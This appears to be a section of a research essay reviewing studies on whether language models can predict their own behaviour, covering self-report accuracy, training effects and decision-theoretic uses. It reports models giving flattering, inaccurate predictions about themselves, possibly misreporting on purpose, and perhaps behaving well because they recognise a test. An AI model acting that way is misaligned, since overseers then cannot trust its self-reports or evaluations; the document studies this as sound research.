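Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller models at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their self-reports had correlations 0.02 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which does not rule out some improvement. On some tests, frontier models never misbehaved, so there were no differences to predict. Blandfort and Pawar can't tell whether these models behaved well because they recognised the test. Lindsey found that the most capable models were best at noticing injected concepts, but that ability may have little to do with predicting how often a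 model will behave in a certain way.

### The flattering shift

Models consistently made more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were on average 15 percentage points lower. The difference was 9 points when they could see the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher figures for themselves.

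The wording of the question may explain part of this. When Blandfort and Pawar asked "would you", models tended to state a policy, such as "I would not", and give a rate of exactly zero. When asked about a typical assistant, the same models estimated a frequency. In 27% of the paired answers on individual test items, the model gave zero for itself and a higher figure for AI agents in general, while in 3% it did the reverse. Some of these answers look like commitments, which is how van Fraassen interpreted statements of one's own probability, and they were poor forecasts.

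The models might also have deliberately misreported their behaviour. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar used a survey technique that asks a model how many behaviours on a list it would show, but not which ones. The technique did not improve the predictions, although this result can't fully rule out misreporting.

Briggs's correction, which subtracts an agent's expected bias, would help only partly. Direct self-reports were on average 19 points below the measured rates, so adding 19 points would remove the average error. But adding the same amount to every prediction leaves the correlation at 0.04, so the corrected predictions still wouldn't show in which situations the model was most likely to misbehave.

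### The fixed-point problem

Training can teach a model about its own behaviour, but it can also change that behaviour. Suppose a model agrees with 60% of some set of statements, and its developers train it to report 60%. The training makes it agree more often, so its true rate is now 70%. If they start again from the original model and train it to report 70%, its rate becomes 75%, and the report is wrong again. If the true rate after training is always 0.4 + 0.5p, where p is the rate the developers teach, the report is correct only when

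p = 0.4 + 0.5p, so p = 0.8

This is a fixed point like those in FixDT, except that training affects the model's behaviour as well as its beliefs. Repeated rounds would approach 80% in this example, but they might not for a real model.

Blandfort and Pawar trained each of four models for one round on its own answers to yes-or-no questions, then tested whether it could predict how strongly it leaned towards "yes" on new topics. The correlation between predicted and actual leanings rose from 0.76 to about 0.95 for Gemma, and from −0.17 to about 0.72 for a DeepSeek model. Gemma's behaviour hardly changed during training, while Llama's changed about five times as much, and Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama was partly describing its behaviour from before training.

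After training, some models predicted their own demographic bias better, but a simple average of other models' behaviour also predicted that bias better. Some of the apparent gain in self-knowledge therefore came from the models becoming more typical, which made their behaviour easier for anyone to predict.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found a partial solution. They trained a small Qwen model to predict how its answers would change if a cue, such as a hint in the question, were removed. They took the training labels from the model's original behaviour and penalised changes to that behaviour. The behaviour still drifted a little, so some of the labels became out of date.

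When the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time in a test with hints, 82% in a test of moral judgements and 63% in a test of refusals. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further, and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. When Guo and colleagues made some of the training answers wrong, the explanations still matched current behaviour as long as about 70% of the answers were right.

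This looks more like inside knowledge than anything in Karvonen's experiments, because the training data contained no information about the drift. Guo and colleagues think the model learned to produce its explanations using some of the same processing that produces its behaviour. They support this with the finding that changes to the model's activations that altered its answers also altered its explanations, with a correlation of 0.89. But each of their models learned about one kind of cue in one task, whereas Karvonen's had to handle thousands of unrelated causes.

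Learning one form of self-prediction may not help with another. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's training on Llama, and the model's accuracy in predicting features of single replies rose from 46% to 74%. But its direct predictions of how often it would behave in various ways barely improved, from a correlation of 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model begins to form its reply to a question as soon as it reads it, so training can teach it to report that reply early, but no single reply contains the model's average behaviour across many situations. They haven't tested this explanation.

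### When stated preferences predict behaviour

Models' statements about themselves are sometimes informative. Blandfort and Pawar cite several studies in which stated preferences or values predicted behaviour in particular settings, including *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* (2026), by Slama and colleagues. They object that these studies lack a comparison with other models or with AI assistants in general. A model that says it prefers helping people to harming them will probably act accordingly, but so will most other assistants, so the correct prediction doesn't show that the model has special knowledge of itself. The statement is still useful to someone who only wants to forecast the model's behaviour.

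An agent can also have consistent stated preferences that it doesn't act on. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a ranking to each model's choices in each of four subject areas. The rankings predicted new choices with 94% accuracy on average, yet the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

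*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences inferred from models' answers with their choices in the last round of various games, when there were no future rounds to plan for. The two differed most consistently over the model's own monetary payoff. How well the answers predicted results for the partner or the environment depended on the game and the model. Eells's argument about Newcomb's problem requires an agent that knows its own desires, and it is doubtful that a model whose stated interest in money doesn't match its choices meets this condition.

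### Using self-predictions to make decisions

An EDT agent in a prisoner's dilemma would be poor at judging how similar the other player is if it compared their self-descriptions, because Blandfort and Pawar found that models describe themselves in similar ways even when they behave differently. In the earlier game with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, an unrelated player cooperates half the time. If two models' descriptions suggest a 60% chance that they run the same program, each should cooperate. If the real chance is 30%, cooperating is worth 1.95 and defecting 2.4, so the mistake lowers the expected payoff by 0.45. Measuring how both models behave in similar situations would give a better estimate.

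The flattering shift matters more when an agent decides whether to bind itself. In the earlier example, binding is worth 8, while waiting is worth 10 if the later self chooses well and −50 if it doesn't. Suppose a model would choose badly 20% of the time but predicts only 1%. It values waiting at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4, so it waits, although waiting is worth −2. If it instead estimated how often AI agents in general would choose badly, its answer might be 15 points higher, at 16%. That is still too low, but the model would then value waiting at 0.84 × 10 − 0.16 × 50 = 0.4 and correctly bind itself.
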